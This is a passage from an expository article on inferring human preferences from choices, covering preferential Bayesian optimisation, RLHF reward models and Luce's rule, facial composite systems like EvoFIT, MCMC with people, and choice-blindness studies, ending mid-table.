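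The people in this test could see the target, so their criterion was very clear. The problem was also small. In simulations with six parameters, the method did better than choosing by uncertainty, but neither came close to reliably finding the best candidate within 50 comparisons, the most the researchers thought anyone would tolerate. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) still describes large numbers of parameters as a weakness of existing methods, and attributes it to searching the whole space at once. Its versions concentrate on promising regions and did considerably better on mathematical test functions and control tasks.

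Others have changed how the program values a question. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact way to calculate how much the answer to a comparison is expected to improve the program's best choice. This often outperformed existing rules on benchmark problems, though not in every situation. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) deals with candidates that are costly to make. In its example, a search for the best avocado toast, it makes sense to compare each new recipe with one the cook has already prepared.

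All these methods assume the chooser has one fixed set of values. But people may change their goal during a search or have no preference between some candidates, as Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. If someone picks A over B and later B over A, the usual methods treat the reversal as noise. Ou and colleagues compared six ways of answering in a study of 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour corrections to photographs. They recommend showing several candidates together and letting people rank them and indicate how far apart they are.

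### Learning from other people's choices

A search that lasts only 10 or 20 generations may end before the program has learned much about the chooser. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, proposed using neural networks trained on previous users in the meantime. In each generation, the program selects the stored network whose predictions are closest to the current user's ratings, applies it to 200 candidates and shows the best. In simulations, this sped up the search when the users were similar but could slow it down when they weren't.

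The researchers then measured how much real people's ratings differ. Experts judging designs for tiny machines differed by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale. People judging whether the lighting made a computer-generated figure look like a film heroine differed by 1.5 points. For logos, the difference was 1.8 points for how cool each logo was and 1.9 for how much people wanted it. Two people choosing among the five scores at random would differ by about 2. Borrowed models are therefore promising when people share expertise or judge a familiar impression, but one person's taste in logos barely helps predict another's. Henmi and colleagues inferred this by comparing the differences with their simulations; they did not test borrowed models in searches with real users.

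*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes PASTA, a system that generates images from text and divides people into types instead of borrowing one person's model. The user writes a short request, which the program expands into four more-detailed versions, and it generates four images from each. The user picks the best group of four, and the program uses this choice to write the next versions. A session lasts five rounds.

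To train PASTA, the researchers built a model with a separate set of scores for each type of user. Nobody labels the types in advance. Training estimates the probability that each set of choices came from each type, adjusts each type's scores to fit the choices that probably belong to it, and repeats both steps. Luce's rule converts the scores into the probability of picking each group of images. Predictions improved as the researchers added types, until about 16. With a moderate number of types, the model was about 70% accurate on data from human raters. Some types clearly favoured particular subjects, such as animals or food.

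The researchers also used the model to simulate users. In tests with people, PASTA did slightly worse than the untrained system when trained only on data from simulated users. It did better when trained on data from real people, and best when trained on both. The model had captured something about how people choose, but not enough for simulated data to replace data from real people.

The reward model used in RLHF is also a surrogate model. A neural network gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

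$$-\log P(\text{chosen answer over rejected answer}).$$

Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger if the choice was unexpected. It is proportional to the probability the model had given the rejected answer, which is 0.27 if the model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance and 0.95 if it gave it only 5%. An ordinary reward model combines comparisons from many people but has a single score for each answer, so it has no equivalent of PASTA's types. Training a language model on these scores works only if they are accurate, and raising them too far can make the answers worse even when most of the scores are good estimates.

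### When similar candidates split the vote

Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B is always $e^{u_A - u_B}$, whatever else is in the candidate set. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If someone is twice as likely to pick A as B, adding C may reduce both probabilities, but A remains twice as likely as B.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why this is unrealistic with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they choose each half the time. Luce's rule therefore gives the two words equal values, and "feline" has the same value as "cat". If all three are on offer, the rule predicts that a third of people will choose each word. But a synonym for "cat" shouldn't make anyone stop liking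 dogs. Half should still choose "dog", and the cat lovers should divide their choices between the other two. (A new candidate can also change how people see the existing ones, but that isn't necessary for the rule to fail.)

The error can make a less popular kind of answer look better than a more popular one. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. Each candidate set contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular messages split their supporters and get 30% of the choices each, while the third gets 40%. Luce's rule fits these figures only if the less popular message's value is higher by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. A language model trained on these values earns more reward for the kind of message that most people don't want, which the researchers call a perverse incentive. If people had compared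 one message of each kind, the popular one would have won 60% of the time and had the higher value.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real reward model. The question was whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and the candidates were short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. An AI model simulated the choosers, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. When the training data contained one answer of each kind, the reward model predicted the choice correctly in about 70% of test comparisons. When it contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated choosers still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

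The flaw isn't pronounced in standard reward models because developers usually train them on pairs. But it can matter even with pairs if a method treats the probability a language model gives a message as that message's value. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, but there are 10 ways to phrase the first and 100 ways to phrase the second. Training makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second, so the language model expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

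Interactive evolution is especially prone to producing near-copies because offspring resemble their parents. A screen might show 15 descendants of one image and 5 of another, from which a chooser picks one favourite. If the chooser picks from the first family 60% of the time and has no preference within either family, each member of the first gets 4% of the picks and each member of the second gets 8%. A surrogate model that used Luce's rule would rate the second family higher, and the more of the screen a family filled, the lower the model would rate its members.

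The rankings that Ou and colleagues recommend would help here if the program split each ranking into pairs. In the example with three messages, 60% of people would rank both popular messages above the third, and the pairs would show that preference.

### One chooser with two criteria

Even with pairs, a model can put the wrong candidate first if the chooser's criterion changes between occasions. Suppose someone is choosing between sofas A, B and C. On 60% of occasions they care mostly about colour and would rank the sofas A, B, C. On the other 40% they care mostly about shape and would rank them B, C, A. The person may not notice that their criterion changes, and the program records only which sofa they pick.

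Suppose a person chooses A over B in 60% of comparisons, A over C in 60%, and B over C every time. If they compare each pair 100 times, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 100 = 140 and C wins 40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results ranks B first, even though A beats each rival more often than it loses. The model scores B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A.

| Comparison | Actual result | Prediction of the fitted model |
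|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model mispredicts the results for each pair, but it correctly predicts each candidate's total wins. For A, it predicts a total of 120 wins when each pair is compared 100 times, exactly as observed. The totals match because raising a candidate's value improves the fit whenever that candidate has won more often than predicted, and the adjustments stop only when every predicted total equals the actual one. When all pairs are compared equally often, the candidate with the most wins therefore gets the highest value.

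The result also depends on which questions the program asks. If it left out C, A would come first. If it kept C but compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A and B would tie. If it compared them more often than that, A would lead. Programs that choose their own questions often concentrate on the leading candidates, so for a chooser like this, which questions they ask can determine which candidate comes first.

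*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a person's answer but isn't part of the model's input, such as the criterion they have in mind, the day of the week or, when many people contribute comparisons, who is answering. It proves that with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the standard method ranks candidates by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to each of the others. The name comes from a voting system that ranks candidates the same way. In the sofa example, the averages are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

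Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how much the chooser cares on each occasion. Suppose the sofas are worth 10, 9 and 0 to them when colour matters, and 0, 10 and 5 when shape matters. On average A is worth 6 and B is worth 9.4, so B is a good compromise. But the values could also be 10, 1 and 0 for colour, and 0, 2 and 1 for shape. A is still worth 6 on average, but B is worth only 1.4. The person would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that deterministically learns values from comparisons alone can always recover the order of the average values, even with unlimited data.

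They also proved that the standard method does rank candidates by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to each one. The ordinary inconsistency Thurstone described is therefore fairly harmless, at least with enough comparisons. Problems arise when criteria favour some candidates and count against others.

When the choices come from many people, the same problem can put a minority at a disadvantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI adviser for students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model gives that information a low score, although it would help the poorer students far more than it would bother the others. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sofa comparisons came from a population in which 60% preferred A, those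 people could make A win by pretending to like C better than B. A would still have 120 wins, but B would fall to 80 and C would rise to 100.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by estimating a range of values for each candidate instead of one. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the choices. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, about half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input did not identify the criterion used for each comparison. The features of the answers explained 53% of the variation in estimated value for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

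The ranges also helped to spot answers that did well by one criterion and badly by the other. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13% in the best version, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This kind of caution suits safety better than taste, because it would penalise sofa A for ranking last on shape even if the chooser loved its colour.

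### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers usually respond to such failures by changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers instead. They taught people the scoring rules of a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared short clips of the vehicle's route.

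Most RLHF methods for this kind of task assume that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle scores more points. But people may instead judge the quality of the vehicle's decisions, which the researchers measure by how far they fall short of the best possible ones. Someone judging this way may prefer a clip in which the vehicle heads straight for its destination without reaching it to one in which it collects a few coins and wanders off. Without prompting, people's answers were closer to this second model.

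In groups of about 40 people, showing them each clip's points, or how far its decisions fell short, moved their answers significantly towards the corresponding model. This isn't practical in ordinary use, because calculating these numbers requires already knowing what people want. Teaching people to work out the numbers themselves also succeeded, in groups of 10. However, the answers of those who learned to count points produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's.

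When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, training to count points still changed their answers, but training to judge decisions didn't. Those trained to judge decisions reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out.

The simplest method was to reword the question, which the researchers tested with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers significantly towards counting points. Asking which path showed better decision-making had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. This wording shifted answers significantly towards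 judging the decisions.

One objection is that this changes what the program measures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave people's underlying values alone and change only how people use them to answer. This claim is reasonable in their experiments, because they had taught everyone the scoring rules and could check the learned values against them. The question "Which do you prefer?" was also ambiguous, and a clearer question can reduce the confusion. In the researchers' lottery example, a person can consistently believe that winning is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

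With sofas there are no scoring rules to check against. Asking "Which has the better colour?" in the earlier example would make the choices perfectly consistent, with A winning every comparison, because the question removes shape from the decision. The data would no longer show that the person cared about shape on 40% of occasions. If someone hasn't decided what matters to them, the question may supply the criterion it was supposed to reveal.

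## Recognising a result that one cannot describe

A witness to a robbery may be able to recognise the robber's face but not describe it. This case is about as favourable as any for choosing among candidates, because there is a real face to match and the witness has seen it.

Older police systems rely on description. The witness says what they remember, then picks eyes, a nose, a mouth and other features from a collection, and an operator assembles these into a *composite*, a picture to show to the police and the public. Johnston points out in *Evaluating a New Technique for Improving Eyewitness Identification* that we all recognise our mothers but might have trouble describing their features. People also tend to recognise faces as wholes, so choosing one part at a time may interfere with recognition.

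### Breeding a face from memory

*Tracking a Criminal Suspect Through Face-Space with a Genetic Algorithm* (Caldwell and Johnston, 1991) describes FacePrints, a program that breeds a likeness of a culprit from a witness's ratings. It builds each face from 35 binary digits, seven for each of five features. Five of the seven select one of 32 shapes, such as a type of nose, and the other two set the feature's position. This allows $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, faces. The witness sees 20 random faces one at a time and rates each from 1 to 9 for any resemblance to the culprit, without having to know why it looks similar. The program then breeds the next 20, giving more offspring to faces with higher ratings.

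Johnston first tested this on a simulated witness who knew exactly how far each face was from the target. After 20 generations, or 400 faces, the score reached 88% of the maximum. People made much slower progress. Forty students looked at a face for ten seconds and immediately began to breed a likeness of it. Johnston measured how far each feature was from the right one in the program's collection, on a scale up to 127. Over seven generations, the average distance fell from about 30 to 25 for students who could see their previous best face, and to 29 for those who couldn't. The students also complained that good features disappeared between generations, so Johnston let users lock a feature once it looked right.

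In the main experiment, 121 students each watched one of three videos of a staged robbery, each with a different robber and ending with a ten-second still of the robber's face. The students bred a composite of the face over ten generations, either immediately, three days later or a week later. Judges then looked at the composites and had five guesses at which of 36 photographs showed the robber, so random guessing would succeed 14% of the time.

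After the delays of three and seven days, Johnston also checked whether the students themselves could pick out the robber. Those who identified him on their first choice had made composites that led judges to him 44% of the time. That is fairly good, because even a composite made from the robber's own features succeeded only 70% of the time for the two more distinctive men. The third robber had an average face. None of the students recognised him after either delay, and no judge identified him from their composites. Since nobody used an older system, the experiment can't show whether breeding a face works better than assembling one.

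Police have used two later systems, EvoFIT and EFIT-V. With EvoFIT, the witness repeatedly selects whole faces, or the central part of faces, and the program breeds them. The witness can then adjust the apparent age and other general qualities of the result. *Police sketch artist evolves* (2009) describes how EFIT-V starts from a rough description, such as a young white man with dark hair. The witness sees nine faces that fit the description and marks the best and the worst. The program then makes nine variations on the best one, taking account of the faces the witness rejected.

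### How often people recognise the composites

In an early test of EvoFIT, people correctly named 10% of its faces, compared with 17% of those made with the feature-by-feature system E-FIT. Frowd, Hancock and Carson, who report the test in *EvoFIT*, found that the system had trouble showing people at the right age.

The results for later versions are much better. Frowd, Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *A decade of evolving composite techniques*, combined 23 studies with similar procedures. In a typical study, someone looks at a photograph of a footballer they don't know, often for a minute. Hours or days later, they describe him to a trained operator who hasn't seen the photograph, and together they make a composite. Football fans then try to name it. Altogether, 432 people made composites and 637 others tried to name them, giving 6,464 answers.

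The combined estimates are 56% correct for EvoFIT, 22% for sketches by an artist and 15% for feature systems. The 56% is an estimate adjusted for differences between the studies. Only one EvoFIT group did better than that, and its members made their composites immediately after seeing the face. The police usually have to wait at least a day or two, so the ranges below, which cover the groups that had an ordinary interview, give a better idea of what to expect.

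| System | Delay before making the composite | Correct names |
|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature | none | 18–32% |
| Feature by feature | 3.5 hours | 8–22% |
| Feature by feature | 2 days | 0–11% |
| Artist's sketch | 1–2 days | 7–16% |
| EvoFIT, hair blurred | 1–2 days | 18–27% |
| EvoFIT, hair hidden until near the end | 1 day | 37–46% |

EvoFIT still has a large advantage, although most of the evidence comes from comparing different studies, with different faces and operators. In the only study that compared EvoFIT directly with a feature system, after a two-day delay, people correctly named 22% of the EvoFIT composites of snooker players and 4% of the feature-system composites. Two of EvoFIT's developers are among the researchers who combined the studies. The developers' *Helping the police to create the face of a criminal* also reports police trials in which about 60% of EvoFIT composites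 led police to a suspect, against about 5% for feature systems. But the suspect may not be the culprit, whereas laboratory researchers know whose face each composite is meant to show.

Hiding the hair helps because strangers and acquaintances look at different things. We remember an unfamiliar face largely by its hair and outline, but we recognise people we know mainly by the eyes, brows and mouth. The witness is usually a stranger to the culprit, while the person who names the composite knows him. If the hair is visible, the witness tends to favour faces with the right hair, which is a genuine likeness but not quite the one the other person needs. In one study, hiding the hair until the rest of the face was finished raised correct naming from 23% to 46%.

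The interview also matters. In some studies, witnesses described the face, spent a minute thinking about the person's character, and then judged the whole face on seven qualities, such as honesty and masculinity. In one experiment with a system that builds faces from separate features, this raised correct naming from 9% to 41%. So part of the benefit comes from getting witnesses to think about the whole face, which they can do without breeding faces.

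Breeding whole faces doesn't guarantee good results either. In the only naming study of EFIT-V that Frowd and colleagues found, people correctly named 20% of the composites after a short delay, compared with about 27% for feature systems in similar conditions. Frowd and colleagues suspect that EFIT-V did poorly because it leaves the hair visible. However, this is a single study, and EFIT-V is a rival to their own system.

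### Whether making a composite changes the memory

A witness who has looked at 200 similar faces might later mistake one of them for the culprit. This would be a serious problem if the police then asked the witness to view a line-up.

Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants and found that making a composite did no significant harm to memory. When the culprit was in the line-up, 62% of people who had made a composite picked him, compared with 66% of those who hadn't. When he was absent, 29% of those who had made a composite picked someone, compared with 30% of the others.

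In one experiment, only 10% of the people who had made a composite identified the culprit, against 84% of the others. Another study used the same feature-by-feature program, the same three minutes of exposure to the face and almost the same delay, but the corresponding figures were 98% and 100%. The first result therefore looks unusual, although a test that nearly everyone passes could easily miss a smaller effect. Without the two experiments from the paper that reported the 10% figure, the odds of a correct identification are almost the same whether or not people make a composite (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.40), though a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

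Most of these studies used older systems, so they provide less evidence about the effect of looking at many whole faces. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology, Utilizing Holistic Construction* (2019) found that whole-face systems did not lead to more mistaken identifications than older systems did.

### Matching a coffee and lighting a figure

Memory is less of a problem when the chooser can compare each candidate with the target. Takagi describes an experiment with a Berlin coffee roasting company to find a blend of five kinds of beans that tasted like a given coffee. Three professional tasters judged the blends, and an evolutionary program adjusted the proportions until the tasters could no longer tell the blend from the target. The researchers had first tried the program on simpler problems, such as mixing three coloured liquids and water to match the colour of cherry brandy.

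Three tasters are a small panel, but professionals should be more likely than most people to notice a difference. The program only had to find a blend that the tasters couldn't distinguish from the target, which is easier than finding the exact recipe.

In the lighting experiment mentioned earlier, choosing helped novices but not experienced designers, who already knew what they intended. Each lamp had a position, an on/off switch and 16 levels of brightness. Most people can tell good lighting from bad, but the novices didn't know which settings would create the impression they wanted. When they adjusted the lamps by hand, they worked by trial and error and took longer than when they chose.

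We can also learn something about a person from the lighting they chose. *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* (Takagi, 2008) describes a study in which three people with schizophrenia and five students used the same kind of program to evolve happy and sad lighting. The researchers placed the results on a scale from happy to sad and used the distance between each person's two designs to measure their emotional range. With only three patients, the study illustrates the idea but can't establish much about schizophrenia. A small distance might also mean that someone got bored and stopped early.

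### Mapping a person's idea of a giraffe

An evolved picture shows one result that the chooser accepted, but a person's idea of a giraffe covers many shapes, some more typical than others. Sanborn and Griffiths use choices to map the whole range in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. A program moves from one possibility to another at random, following a rule that makes it visit each one in proportion to its probability. In Sanborn and Griffiths's version, a person decides whether to make each move.

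Let $f(x)$ be the probability of shape $x$ in the person's idea of a giraffe. The program shows the current shape $x$ next to an altered version $x'$ and asks which is the giraffe. The chosen shape becomes the current one, and the program alters it again. Suppose the person picks $x'$ with probability

$$A(x \to x') = \frac{f(x')}{f(x) + f(x')}.$$

This is Luce's rule for two candidates, with $f$ in place of $e^u$.

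An example with only two shapes, whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, shows why the choices sample from $f$. The program always proposes the shape a person is not at. If 800 of 1,000 people are at the first shape, 20% of them, or 160, will switch to the second. Of the 200 at the second, 80%, also 160, will switch to the first, so the number at each shape stays the same.

The same argument works for any number of shapes, as long as the program is as likely to propose $x'$ from $x$ as $x$ from $x'$. If that probability is $q$, the rate of moves from $x$ to $x'$ is

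$$f(x)\,q\,A(x \to x') = q\,\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{f(x) + f(x')}.$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves in the two directions cancel for every pair. If the program's small alterations can eventually turn any shape into any other, the chain settles into this balance whichever shape it starts from. After discarding the early choices, we can treat the shapes it visits as samples from $f$.

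This requires the person to keep the same idea of a giraffe throughout and to judge only how well the two shapes fit it. It also requires the person to be inconsistent to a particular degree, so that someone who considers one shape four times as probable as another still chooses the less probable one 20% of the time.

Sanborn and Griffiths give a reason why people might do this. If you know that exactly one of the two shapes is a giraffe, and you have no other reason to favour either, the formula gives the probability that $x'$ is the giraffe. In many experiments, people choose options in proportion to their probabilities instead of always picking the most probable one.

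Sanborn and Griffiths represent more decisive people by raising each $f$ in the formula to a power $\gamma$. The choices then sample from a distribution proportional to $f^\gamma$. Its peaks are in the same places, but if $\gamma$ is greater than 1, it makes the person's idea look narrower than it is. For a bell curve, $\gamma = 4$ halves the standard deviation. Someone who always picked the better shape would reach a peak and stay there. That might produce an excellent giraffe, but it wouldn't show which other shapes the person would call a giraffe.

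To check the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people a category whose distribution the researchers knew. People learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, which could be any height within a range. They then saw pairs of fish and picked the one they thought came from the farm, though the program had generated both from their earlier choices. Each person made 240 choices, in three chains that started from different heights.

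The average heights recovered from the choices were close to the ones people had learned. People who had learned a wider range of heights produced a wider range, although the estimated ranges tended to be too wide. These results cover 40 of the 50 participants. The researchers excluded eight of the others because their chains never crossed, which suggested that the chains hadn't converged. The method therefore worked well for most people on a category with a single dimension, but the reported averages leave out the people for whom it worked least well.

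Sanborn and Griffiths also used it to map ideas of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, with stick figures defined by nine numbers. In the one person's results they show, the chains for each animal started from the same three figures but ended in different regions, and the average figure in each region looked like the right animal. The person didn't have to say how long a giraffe's neck should be. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli*, later adapted the method to large databases of images and texts, where the candidates already exist and a program can't create new ones by slightly changing a number.

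### Letters in random noise

A person's choices can reveal what they are looking for even when it isn't there. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people white noise, in which every point has a random brightness. Observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in some of the images. In a second experiment, observers believed they saw a smile on a face.

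The researchers used *reverse correlation* to find out what had influenced the answers. The basic idea is to average the noise in the images where someone reported an S and subtract the average of the rest. Suppose the person has a template that gives each point $i$ a weight $w_i$, and says yes when the noise $n$ happens to match it well, meaning that $\sum_i w_i n_i$ is high. Then

$$\text{average of } n_i \text{ for yes} - \text{average of } n_i \text{ for no} \;\approx\; c\,w_i,$$

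where $c$ is the same positive number for every point. If the person imagines a dark S, the points along its curve will be slightly darker on average in the images they accept. Points that don't affect the answer will average out. This takes a lot of images, because the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of their number. Averaging 10,000 images reduces it to a hundredth of the noise in one.

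Gosselin and Schyns recovered pictures of the letter and the smile in this way. cogsci.nl describes a later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns in which people looked for faces in noise. Averaging the images each person selected produced a recognisable face, which differed from person to person.

The observers knew what an S looks like, and their choices revealed it. They were wrong only about what was on the screen. The researchers could easily establish this because they had generated the noise and knew it contained no S. They could also check the fish against the heights they had taught, and the tasters could compare the blend with the original coffee.

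The police can't make such a check while they are still looking for the culprit. In Johnston's experiment, the students who had seen the average-looking robber days earlier rated 200 faces and produced a composite, although none of them could recognise him. They may have been guessing, or choosing faces that fitted their idea of a robber. Asking them wouldn't have settled which, because people can sincerely give false reasons for their choices. Repeating the search from different starting faces would help detect guessing, because a guesser's results would probably differ. But someone with a firm idea of what robbers look like could arrive at much the same wrong face every time.

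## Choices with no settled preference behind them

A program that asks people to choose always gets an answer, even from someone with no opinion. Other people find a reason for their answer only when asked, and a different question might have led them to a different reason. Researchers have studied both cases since the 1960s with opinion surveys, bets and photographs, and have recently begun to look for both in the comparisons that train AI models.

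### Answers from people with no opinion

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper about the data behind RLHF, that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding "I don't know" to a survey's options changes the results dramatically.

The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question about government policy, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed view and the rest answered at random. If the share with a fixed view is $s$, the share who take the same side twice is

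$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

At 65%, $s$ is 0.3, so 70% of people would have had no opinion to report. This model almost exactly matched the answers about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses the same interviews but rejects this conclusion, because people can have an attitude and still vary in their answers. If everyone leaned towards one side and answered accordingly about 77% of the time, they would also take the same side twice 65% of the time. A third interview wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that 47.5% of people would take the same side all three times. With a fourth, the predictions would still be close, at 39% for the earlier account and 36% for this one.

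A program that learns from choices could discover a 77% leaning by asking often enough, but it has no preference to discover in someone who chooses at random. Interest in a subject seems to make preferences more settled, since people who had brought up a topic themselves gave Converse's interviewers much more stable answers about it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, contrasts this with the view that a value exists before anyone measures it, as a body temperature does. Thurstone's model of choice fits the second view because it assumes a hidden value and some random error. If people construct their preferences, the way a program asks a question can affect the preference itself.

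The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars. Both bets are worth just under 4 dollars on average.

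About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more for it. But 127 students put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. They had also rated the strength of each preference, and those ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so they weren't simply indifferent.

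Two further experiments used buying prices and real bets. The table gives the share of choices that people contradicted when they set prices.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher | Chose the risky bet but priced the safe one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

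One kind of reversal is much more common than the other, which carelessness wouldn't explain. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win, then lower it too little to account for the odds. When they choose, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the probabilities.

People can contradict themselves in this way and still be consistent within each method. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safe bet over a risky one all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time but wanted 500, 650 and 550 points for the risky one. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. A program that only repeated the choice would record a firm preference for the safe bet, and one that only repeated the pricing would record the opposite.

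Slovic describes a similar experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose the safe bet in one pair priced the risky one higher. Economists who doubted such results tried stronger incentives and other precautions, but still found the same reversals. Researchers later eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone breeding sofa designs on a screen also chooses repeatedly, but faces no penalty for inconsistency.

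Choosing tends to give extra weight to whichever quality seems most important, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than pricing. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

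Someone choosing a sofa may pick by colour alone if colour matters most to them, even though they would accept a slightly worse colour for a much better shape if they had to weigh the two. A program that learns only from their picks would overestimate how much they care about colour.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people described differences they thought they saw. Anyone who treated these choices as preferences would conclude that one pair was much better than another. Shuffling the pairs would prevent that mistake,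 but people would still have no preference to report.

This experiment shows that many people's reasons must have been wrong, but it doesn't show which people's. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals whose reasons were wrong. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. For three of the pairs, he used a hidden card to hand over the other photograph instead.

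People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Later reports of having noticed something raised the total to at most 26%. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

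The reasons people gave for choosing swapped photographs were as detailed, confident and emotional as those they gave for photographs that hadn't been swapped. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real and that people hadn't just been afraid to say something odd was going on.

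Even when people do object to a result, they may not be comparing it with their preference. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action, so people seem to check their actions as well as the outcomes.

### Swapping people's choices between AI answers

Wu tried the same trick with the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it.

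Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant, choosing between two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", picked the one about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The participants' reasons give a more mixed picture:

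| Response to the swap | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed it | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

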